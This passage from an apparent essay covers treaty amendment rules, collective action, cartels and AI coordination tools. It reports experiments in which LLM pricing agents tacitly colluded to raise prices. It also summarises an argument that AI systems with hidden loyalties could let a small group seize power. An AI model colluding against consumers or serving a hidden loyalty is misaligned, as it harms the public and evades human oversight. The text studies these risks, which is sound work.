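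The Security Council met on 9 April and expressed concern, though China had opposed even a critical statement. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested weapons in 2006 and 2009, rather than when it withdrew from the treaty. The International Peace Institute (2010) still listed the country's status under the treaty as an open issue for the next review.

A state can leave the NPT and end its nuclear inspections with three months' notice, while oil companies can bring claims against Italy for 20 years after it left the Energy Charter Treaty. The NPT made exit easy partly because states were giving up a weapon that might one day decide whether they survived, and some might not have joined if they could never leave. However, easy exit does not make the treaty's terms easier to revise. A dissatisfied member can either accept a treaty that the five nuclear-weapon states control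 or leave, which would probably frighten its neighbours.

### The failed review of 2026

The eleventh review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to fail. Review conferences work by consensus, so any member can block a statement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the conflict over Iran as the main cause. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that February, and members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches of its obligations and its future access to nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) emphasizes that the United States insisted on mentioning Iran, but also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing new disarmament steps.

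The drafts show what the five would not accept, or at least what the chair thought he had to drop to get an agreement. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), an early version included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The developing countries had worried in 1995 that it would mean this. By the fourth version, the chair had removed the principle, criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, which had expired in February.

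At the end of the conference, the United States proposed keeping seven paragraphs on how to improve the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the reviews of 2015 and 2022 also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. That change might produce more agreed statements, but it would not alter the amendment rule, and the treaty's duties remain in force whether or not a conference reaches agreement.

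### Restraint or hierarchy?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Du Preez and Potter worried in 2003 that other states might follow North Korea out of the treaty, but none has. In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation but thinks it has achieved much less on disarmament.

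The treaty is only partly responsible for this restraint. Du Preez and Potter expected Japan and South Korea to stay non-nuclear mainly because American weapons protected them. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to 12,241 in January 2025 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026), but most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War.

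The same clauses can also seem to entrench a hierarchy. Whether a state may have the bomb depends on a cutoff date, and the states that may have it can veto any change to that rule. They also hold vetoes on the Security Council, which decides how to respond when other members breach the treaty. A campaigner quoted by Geo News accuses the nuclear-armed states of blocking disarmament, expanding their arsenals and provoking others to seek weapons.

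Both readings can be true, and we cannot decide between them from the fact that nearly every state stays in the treaty. Suppose that having no treaty is worth 0 to a non-nuclear state, the present one is worth 5, and one with a timetable for disarmament would be worth 8. The state will stay, and may sincerely defend the treaty at every conference. This shows that it prefers 5 to 0, but not that it would choose 5 if 8 were available. Under the amendment rule, the members cannot get 8 without the consent of the five nuclear-weapon states.

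The NPT therefore gets a mixed result on the working test for lasting cooperation. Most members support having it, but they cannot change its terms unless the most privileged members agree. In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear states instead adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The UN Charter

The United Nations Charter gives its veto holders close to the most protection a veto can provide. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members and then ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of those five can therefore block any amendment that would remove its veto. The Charter also has no withdrawal clause, though Indonesia left in 1965 and returned the next year.

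Even this rule has allowed some change. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified it by 1965. A veto holder may give way if refusing would anger many other states and agreeing would do it little harm. The new seats were temporary and had no veto, so the five permanent members kept their main privilege.

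### What a few treaties can show

A treaty can bind its members tightly and still let them revise it together, as the Montreal Protocol does. It can also let them leave easily while its terms stay almost impossible to change, as with the NPT. But a few famous treaties are not enough to establish how often either arrangement works, or how much the clauses contributed to the results.

The ozone problem was easier than the others. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. A nuclear-weapon state has no substitute that it trusts as much as its weapons. Governments may also accept majority voting only where they already expect to agree. If so, the flexible rule is partly a result of good cooperation rather than its cause.

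Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on whaling lets a large majority change the limits. In 1982 its members voted to suspend commercial whaling, but a member that objects in time can exempt itself. Norway did so and still hunts whales, and Japan left the treaty in 2019. Majority rule did not produce a lasting agreement among countries that wanted different things. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol binds every member.

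Comparing the Montreal Protocol's two revision procedures gives better evidence, since the members and the general problem are the same. At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, the members adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments were binding on all members, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and took effect the following September. The amendment came into force in 1994, but only for the countries that had ratified it, and China and India did not ratify it until 2003. Some of that delay was probably because the amendment covered methyl bromide, a pesticide that many farmers relied on. But even a government with no objection had to complete its own ratification process for the amendment, which the adjustments did not require.

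## Who gains when coordination becomes easier?

Some groups organise much more easily than others, so a tool that reduces the effort of coordinating will not help everyone equally. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake usually organise more easily than large ones, even when the large group would gain more in total.

Suppose five mills supply flour to 100,000 households and secretly agree to raise the price. The higher price costs each household £20 a year, or £2 million in total, and earns each mill an extra £360,000. If the government then considers an inquiry into flour prices, any of the mills would spend £100,000 on lobbying against it, even if the other four paid nothing. No household would spend that much to save £20. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost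 alone. He thought large groups mostly stay unorganised unless they can force people to join or offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as a trade union's legal help.

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson applied this to whole countries. Lobbies and cartels form slowly and seldom dissolve, so they accumulate in stable societies and resist changes that threaten their members' income. He thought this helped explain why West Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain after 1945, since dictatorship, war and occupation had destroyed many of their lobbies and cartels. The comparison is weak evidence, because ruined countries also grow fast for other reasons. But if Olson was right about the mechanism, it would lock a society in without anyone planning it.

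Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that a larger group can be more effective than a smaller one if each extra hour of effort is harder on a person than the last, because the larger group needs less work from each member. A campaign that needs ten minutes from each of 100,000 people may do better than one that needs a year from each of five.

### Which cost does the tool lower?

The households could challenge the mills in court for £500,000, which is only £5 each. But if finding a household and signing it up costs £25, organising them all would cost £2.5 million, more than the higher price costs them in a year. A tool that cut the £25 to 50p would bring the total, including the court case, to £550,000, or £5.50 each. The same tool would hardly help the mills, whose five managers already have one another's phone numbers, so in this case cheaper coordination narrows the gap between the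 two sides.

However, each household would still rather let the others pay the £5.50. Easier communication doesn't change that, and Tabarrok's contracts, which pay people who pledged if the drive fails, raise little money in a large group where only each member knows how much the project is worth to them. The tool helps most when the contribution is small enough that people don't mind making it, or when nobody gains by holding back, as when the users of an inferior technology all move to a better one on the same day.

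The mills' main obstacle is that they don't trust one another. Their agreement is illegal, so no court will enforce it, and each mill can gain by quietly selling below the agreed price. A tool that let them check one another's sales confidentially, or match a price cut within seconds, would remove that obstacle without helping the households, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

### How long cartels last

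Cartels can last for years despite distrust among their members. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Just under 10% ended within two years, and a third of those that lasted more than five years also lasted more than ten. The sample excludes undetected cartels, probably including many that collapsed too quickly to attract attention.

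Studies of international cartels going back to the late nineteenth century find similar average durations, from 5.3 to 8.3 years. Telephones and email therefore did not obviously make cartels last longer, though enforcement also became much tougher over the same period.

Almost 80% of the 81 cartels ended when the authorities intervened. These include cartels that a member reported in return for amnesty, often as a business decision. While the French company Rhône-Poulenc was under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, it reported a second cartel, in methionine, which a growing outside producer had made almost useless. It did not report a third, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. About a sixth broke up before the authorities acted, because members cheated or outsiders took their customers.

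To see what held the others together, Levenstein and Suslow estimated how each feature of a cartel affected its yearly chance of ending, treating collapse and prosecution as separate risks. A third of the cartels had agreed beforehand how to compensate members whose sales fell short. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy vitamins from the rest. Cartels with such agreements were less likely to collapse, while the 19% that actually punished members for cheating were more likely to. Compensation and punishment may not have caused these differences, since only members who trust one another to some extent can run a compensation scheme, and a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish.

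The number of cartel members, which ranged from two to 35, made no difference. This may not count against Olson, because the sample contains only groups that had managed to organise, and many of the larger ones relied on a trade association. Trade associations made cartels less likely to collapse but more likely to be prosecuted, because they made the cartels more visible and left written records.

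A cartel was also more likely to break up if one of its members could not cover its interest payments, since a firm close to bankruptcy cannot wait for future profits. General interest rates had no effect in this sample. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's later study of more than 500 American cartels, found that break-ups were more common when real interest rates were high.

Cartels have long used coordination tools. Cardboard producers in Europe sent their orders, output and sales to Fides, a trustee company in Zurich, which combined the figures and sent back totals that were supposed to be anonymous. Software could do this work faster and distinguish a dishonest member from one that had a bad month. It might also replace the face-to-face meetings that all 81 cartels held. But it could not stop an outsider from building a competing factory, or make a nearly bankrupt member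 willing to give up immediate profits for later ones.

### Prices without an agreement

Pricing programs might also allow sellers to keep prices high without agreeing to anything. "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, provides the best-known early evidence. Each of two simulated firms used a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error how much profit each price tends to bring in each situation. In the simulated market, the product cost 1 to make, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The programs typically earned around 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring over ordinary competition, and around 56% when there were four firms. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own, and then both gradually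 raised their prices again.

The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which would take 97 years if they changed prices every hour. Critics also questioned whether the result was really collusion. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, among others, showed that prices can appear collusive because the programs stop experimenting before they find that a lower price would be more profitable.

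Language models do not need so much practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself but not send messages to the other. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that profit came first, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

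The models' notes seemed to show concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. The researchers report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Both copies of GPT-4 came from the same company, but competing shops might use different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four firms and cheap models from four companies. When all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round. If one firm alone cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others drop to 0.08. If they all then return to competitive prices, it earns about 0.08. The firm gains 0.14 once and then loses about 0.12 every round, so after two rounds of retaliation it is worse off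 than if it had kept its price high.

When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms that all used GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition, though a market with one firm using each model was less collusive than the average single-model market.

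Even within a successful group, the gains went mostly to the followers. Gemini usually opened with the highest price, and the others settled a few cents below it and took the sales. Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded, partly because it responded to new price cuts only about one time in five. Olson observed a similar pattern among people. The member with the most at stake in a small group often contributes more than its share, because the others know it will contribute anyway.

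In these experiments, customers are simulated, no new competitors enter, and no manager can overrule the program. Lee also chose the cheapest models and set their reasoning to the lowest setting. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

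### What competition law can reach

American price-fixing law generally requires an agreement between competitors, so the main recent cases concern firms that send confidential data to a shared program, as the cardboard producers did with Fides. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, accepted a set of terms in November 2025. Glad, the official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described them in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. The company may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

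Two federal appeals courts have ruled on claims over pricing software within 11 months of each other. Both asked whether the software pooled competitors' private information, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). One, the Third Circuit, revived a case that a lower court had dismissed, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). At least 12 states have passed laws or brought actions. Britain's competition authority began investigating hotel chains in February 2026 over data they may have shared through a common supplier. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter, another large landlord in the RealPage case agreed to a proposed settlement and a court let a group of states pursue their own claims.

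Criminal prosecution remains mostly a threat. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* states that the Justice Department has yet to bring a criminal case involving an algorithmic pricing tool. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* cites one arguable exception, the 2015 guilty plea of David Topkins, who sold posters online. But Topkins had agreed on prices with his rivals in the ordinary way and then wrote software to carry out the agreement.

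Glad argues that software makes collusion easier to detect, because every query leaves a log and engineers, data scientists and salespeople all know how the product works. Any of them might come forward, and in January 2026 his department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million in a case about online car auctions. His argument is plausible for firms that knowingly share data, but it applies much less to the experiments above, where the programs had access only to one another's prices and nobody agreed to anything. European law is somewhat broader because it also covers concerted practices and information exchanges that fall short of an agreement, but it is unclear whether it would cover independent programs that react to public prices.

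Requiring companies to tell their models not to collude may not prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested such an instruction in a market where firms choose how much to produce. Lee reports that the instruction did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. Regulators may not learn much from reading the instructions either, since both sets that Fish and colleagues used look harmless.

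### What governments stop people from doing together

A ruler, unlike a competition authority, faces a large group that might organise against him, and he can try to prevent it from doing so. In "How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression", Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors got to them, and later found that about 13% had disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the government were no more likely to disappear than others, but posts about events that might lead people to gather in the street were much more likely to, even when the posts supported the government.

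The three then ran an experiment, published in 2014, in which they wrote 1,200 posts, submitted them at random to 100 sites and recorded which were censored. Posts about events with the potential for collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. The experiment rules out many alternative explanations, such as differences between the people who write the two kinds of post.

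"Consultation and Selective Censorship in China" (Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky, 2019) reanalysed the original data. It argued that much of the criticism the censors had left alone concerned policies on which the government had invited comments, and that the censors were therefore less tolerant than they seemed. The posts are also more than ten years old, and the government has tightened its control since. But the dispute is mainly about how much criticism the censors allow, so the finding about collective action largely stands.

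Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) studied a more direct form of control in "AI-tocracy". They combined Chinese government purchasing contracts with news reports of about 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition technology. To find out whether it worked, the economists compared places when the weather was good for protesting. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

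The companies that won these contracts produced about 50% more software in the following two years, including products for ordinary customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the technology and the regime may strengthen each other. The weather comparison helps separate the effect of the cameras from the tendency of restless places to buy more of them. It works less well at separating the cameras' effect from that of other things those places did, such as training the police differently. Because the unrest figures come from news reports, a local government that got better at suppressing news would also seem to have fewer protests.

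Ordinary people gain from communication tools too. In "Social Media and Protest Participation", Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied the Russian protests of 2011. The social network VK had spread first in the home towns of its founder's fellow students, so some cities had more users for reasons unrelated to politics. A 10% increase in VK users raised the number of protesters by about 19%. Yet VK also increased support for the government, and the protests did not remove it, so a tool can help people protest without giving them any way to force the government to concede.

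### Rulers who need fewer people

When rulers have given in, it has usually been because they depended on other people. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the elite unit that was supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without persuading many humans to help. As an invented example, suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or informing on the rest. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to 82%.

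They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or the head of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty, which those systems might pass on if they helped design their successors. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that are exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. To prevent this, they want AI developers to train systems not to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several bodies.

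The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in physical and military work, and on armed forces allowing it to. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and several companies with similar systems could check one another. But plotters would not have to replace everyone. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups depend largely on expectations, since most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore seize the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. A small but reliable automated force might make that announcement easier to believe.

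Singh's account also supports the main reply to such worries, that wider access to coordination tools would help the many resist. If officers could learn privately that most of their colleagues opposed a coup, the plotters' announcement would fail. Forethought counts this kind of defence among the benefits of coordination technology but offers no evidence that it would outweigh the help to plotters.

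How much people gain from coordinating against a ruler depends on whether the ruler still needs them. A general strike works because the country cannot run without the strikers. If AI systems drive the trains and guard the ministries, people could coordinate perfectly and still have nothing to withhold that the ruler needs. Better coordination would therefore help most before that point, while citizens, legislators and officers could still refuse to hand their jobs to systems controlled by one person.

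### Early access, secrecy and breadth

Access to these tools will probably be unequal at first. Forethought expects some of them to need a lot of computing, which would favour wealthy users by default, while governments and the general public will probably adopt them more slowly than businesses. How much a head start matters depends on what its holders can do with it. If the mills have a pricing tool for two years before the households get one for organising lawsuits, each household loses £40 and may recover some of it in damages. But a faction with two years of exclusive access to systems that can replace an army may be able to stop anyone else from ever getting them.

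Secrecy is harder to judge, because dissidents need it as much as cartels do. Forethought gives the example of a service that would introduce people who share an aim. Governments and companies can use the service's data for surveillance or exploitation if it is shared widely, but keeping everything private lets criminals use the service to collude. A secret ballot avoids part of this problem by hiding each person's vote and publishing the total. Similarly, a tool for citizens could show how many people in a town would join a protest without identifying them.

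A company or ministry has a weaker claim to that kind of privacy. An AI auditor that deletes what it has read could help two governments verify a treaty, but a cartel would find it even more useful than Fides. Glad's logs and witnesses would help catch the cartel only if an outsider could insist that the records be kept.

Giving everyone the same tools doesn't mean everyone benefits equally either. Forethought proposes "charter tech", tools that predict how a set of rules will work in practice and where people could abuse them. It warns that a small group with sole access to the tools could find weaknesses to exploit, and suggests wide access as the remedy. Citizens and officials could then find the same weaknesses, but they would still have to fix them. If a faction can exploit a loophole within a week of finding it, and closing the loophole takes a two-thirds vote in two successive parliaments,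 the faction has the advantage even when everyone has the tools.

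## What does AI add to negotiation, mediation and monitoring?

To change an arrangement together, the members of a group have to learn what the others would accept, strike a deal and check that everyone keeps it. Forethought sketches AI tools for each of these tasks. The first six in the table are ordered roughly from most to least achievable with present technology, and charter tech could support any of them.

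| Tool | What it would do | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Interview up to 300 people separately and draft a position they can all live with | Protection against users who lie or smuggle in instructions |
| Automated negotiation | Let an AI delegate bargain for each side through a neutral system | Security, and delegates that serve a person's real interests |
| Arbitration | Hear both sides of a dispute, rule on it and release money from escrow | Better judgement, ways to weigh conflicting evidence, and proof of neutrality |
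| Matchmaking | Introduce people whose aims fit together | A way to prevent both surveillance and secret collusion |
| Oversight of institutions | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Very few false alarms, and defences against doctored records |
| Confidential verification | Answer agreed questions about one side's secret records | Very high reliability, and proof of what the auditor's computer is running |
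| Charter tech | Search a set of rules for routes to abuse, capture and lock-in | Tests against what happens when real groups change their rules |

Charter tech is the only one of these that would look for lock-in directly. It would turn a charter into a map of roles, powers and voting thresholds, compare the map with a library of known failures, and simulate members who try to exploit the rules. Forethought suggests trying it on DAOs, which change their rules often enough to show whether its predictions were right. A good version might have predicted that Curve's four-year lock-ups would drive its token holders to an intermediary like Convex.

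### How software finds common ground

A facilitation system would first read the background to a decision and talk to each participant in private. It would then map where they agree and disagree, research the open questions, and go back to the people most likely to know something that would change its assessment. It would then propose a statement or a next step, collect complaints and try again, with more rounds for more important decisions.

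Forethought considers this fairly feasible already. The best-tested example is the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 adults in the UK.

Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose among them by treating the predicted rankings as votes. The members then ranked the statements themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised versions.

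To compare the system with people, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups to mediate, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. These mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the round of criticism. The AI's statements were also longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The AI's lead was modest, and its practical advantage is probably speed, since it needed seconds and a person needed several minutes.

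The discussions also changed some minds. Each group's score was the percentage of members on the larger side of a question minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a three-to-two split scored 20 and a four-to-one split scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups of five. The score did not rise in groups that only read one another's opinions. However, views seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be private mediation in general.

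Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but 200 formed a demographically representative citizens' assembly that met online for three weekly sessions. There was some evidence that the assembly's opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of its nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Groups that saw more slanted statements were not clearly more likely to move in the direction of the slant, so political bias in the model is a less likely explanation for the shifts, though it may have had a small effect.

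The Habermas Machine cannot check facts, so it can produce an inaccurate statement when the group is misinformed. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A follow-up essay from the Habermas Machine team, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, still finds relatively little empirical work on how well such tools perform.

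### Can an agreed statement hide dissent?

If a mediator wins approval by smoothing over objections, a group may not notice that some of its members want to change course. Tessler and colleagues tested for one version of this by measuring how closely each of their AI mediator's statements matched the opinions of the majority and the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the system did not simply take the majority's side. Even so, majorities gained supporters more often than minorities did.

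A statement can mention a dissenting view and still exaggerate how much people agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 critique by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. That is a reasonable defence if the statement describes the disagreement, but a high approval rating alone does not show whether people share a view or only accept the statement as a fair account of their differences.

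Hidden dissent is a bigger problem where some members have power over others. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI system posted its own counterarguments, and the junior members felt less marginalised and more satisfied. In another, it paraphrased the junior member's private views and mixed them with its own arguments, so nobody could tell whose they were. Junior members then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages from a machine. A related paper, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), acknowledges that the researchers did not test the obvious alternative, adding a second human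 dissenter.

A mediator also cannot report objections from people who are not taking part. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment with three-person groups. Of the groups that discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, 52.8% had no members with opposing views, and agreement in such a group is not evidence that people outside it agree.

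There is therefore some evidence that AI mediation can silence or discourage dissenters, and some that it can help them. The idea that it would lock a group in is conjecture. The Habermas Machine's groups met for an hour at a time and were not bound by their statements, so nobody had to live under an agreement and then try to change it.

### Delegates that bargain

In automated negotiation, an AI delegate would read the relevant documents and ask its principal, the person it represents, what matters most to them. It would then work out a strategy and negotiate with the other delegates through a neutral mediator, which could receive each side's private information without passing it on. The delegate would consult its principal again whenever it was unsure what they wanted on an important point. It would then bring back a proposal and explain the downsides of pressing for more.

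Forethought says that nobody can yet provide the security this needs when the stakes are high. It also says that getting delegates to serve their principals' interests, rather than please them in the moment, is an unsolved problem.

Mathematics also limits what a mediator can achieve. Suppose the lowest price a seller would accept for a machine and the highest price a buyer would pay are each equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100, and each person knows only their own figure. Half the time, a deal would benefit both. But the seller gains by overstating her figure and the buyer by understating his. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in such cases without an outside subsidy. In this example, the best unsubsidised procedure makes a deal only if the buyer's figure is at least £25 above the seller's, which happens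 28% of the time and captures 84% of the possible gains. A more capable mediator cannot recover the rest just by searching harder. Forethought hopes for systems in which people seldom gain by lying, or find it hard to work out when they would.

AI agents can already negotiate low-stakes deals. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Claude's developer, Anthropic, 69 employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then bargained without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

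Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals equally fair with either model. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of these versions and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from a single company and the sums were small, but the result matters for lock-in because people who don't notice a bad deal have no reason to change it.

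Having people approve each offer lets them catch mistakes like the second snowboard, but it can also reduce the gains from using AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with an AI adviser, coach or delegate. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own, but people with an adviser or a coach often altered or ignored them. Delegating seemed to bring larger gains because it skipped this step, although the evidence was only suggestive.

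The effect of AI delegates on the variety of outcomes is less clear. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for their agents than when they bargained for themselves. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), however, points out that a company could use agents to bargain with thousands of suppliers it could not afford to deal with one by one, and that an agent's systematic error would then recur across all those contracts.

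### Acting on last year's opinions

An AI agent that keeps acting for a user who has changed their mind could hold a group to preferences nobody still holds. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a written profile, and can then join discussions on a schedule without asking again. Discussions have no automatic end. In each one, the agents propose statements and rank one another's, and the statement with the broadest support becomes the current consensus.

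Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. The right to correct a delegate achieves little if hardly anyone uses it. However, some of the other users may have been satisfied. Little depended on the outcome, and people might be more careful with a treaty or a pension.

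Correcting an agent's profile also doesn't change the opinions it has already given. Suppose a user changes her mind about nuclear power after her agent has joined 30 discussions of energy policy. If she corrects the profile, the agent will use it in future discussions, but the 30 old opinions will remain until she finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues observe that this problem gets worse the more useful the agent has been.

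This evidence comes from one small site and shows only that corrections were neglected. The idea that neglect would build up into lock-in is conjecture, and a simple safeguard might prevent it. A sunset clause could end a delegate's authority every six months unless its user renewed it, though this wouldn't help if users renewed without reading what they were renewing.

### Checking records without seeing them

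Confidential verification is harder than the other tools because the side with the records may want to deceive the auditor. Suppose a clothing company wants to assure a retailer that none of its suppliers employs children, without revealing who the suppliers are. The two companies choose an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor searches the clothing company's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and weighs the evidence for each possible answer. Its report gives its conclusions and how confident it is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to mislead it. Both companies receive the report, and the auditor's servers then delete the data.

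The clothing company could prepare a false set of records. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell real files from fake ones, and imagines that robots might one day inspect premises and interview staff. The retailer also needs to know that the auditor is running the agreed program, and the clothing company needs to know that the auditor cannot leak or keep its data. The ambitious solution is hardware that proves both, so that neither company has to trust a third party. As a first step, Forethought proposes studying whether two parties in a room with a computer could establish exactly what code it is running. It suggests, with low confidence, that legal and financial audits could be early uses.

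Deletion protects the clothing company but makes mistakes harder to correct. If the auditor wrongly reports child labour, the company can ask for another audit, provided it still has the same records, but the retailer has nothing to re-examine if the auditor wrongly clears the company. An arrangement that relies on such reports needs a way to recheck them, perhaps by leaving a sealed copy of the records with a court.

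A government department may not volunteer for an audit. Forethought's oversight tool would compare the department's public claims with its internal records as they came in, and alert people to serious discrepancies. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Even a low error rate would be a problem at scale, because a system that checked a million records a year and raised a false alarm on one in a thousand would produce a thousand false accusations. The simplest version therefore leaves the important cases to human reviewers in an existing oversight body, which already has legal access to the data.

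Checks like these could make arrangements easier to enforce and to revise. Governments sometimes insist on rigid terms because they cannot tell whether the other side would exploit flexible ones.

### If everyone consults the same mediator

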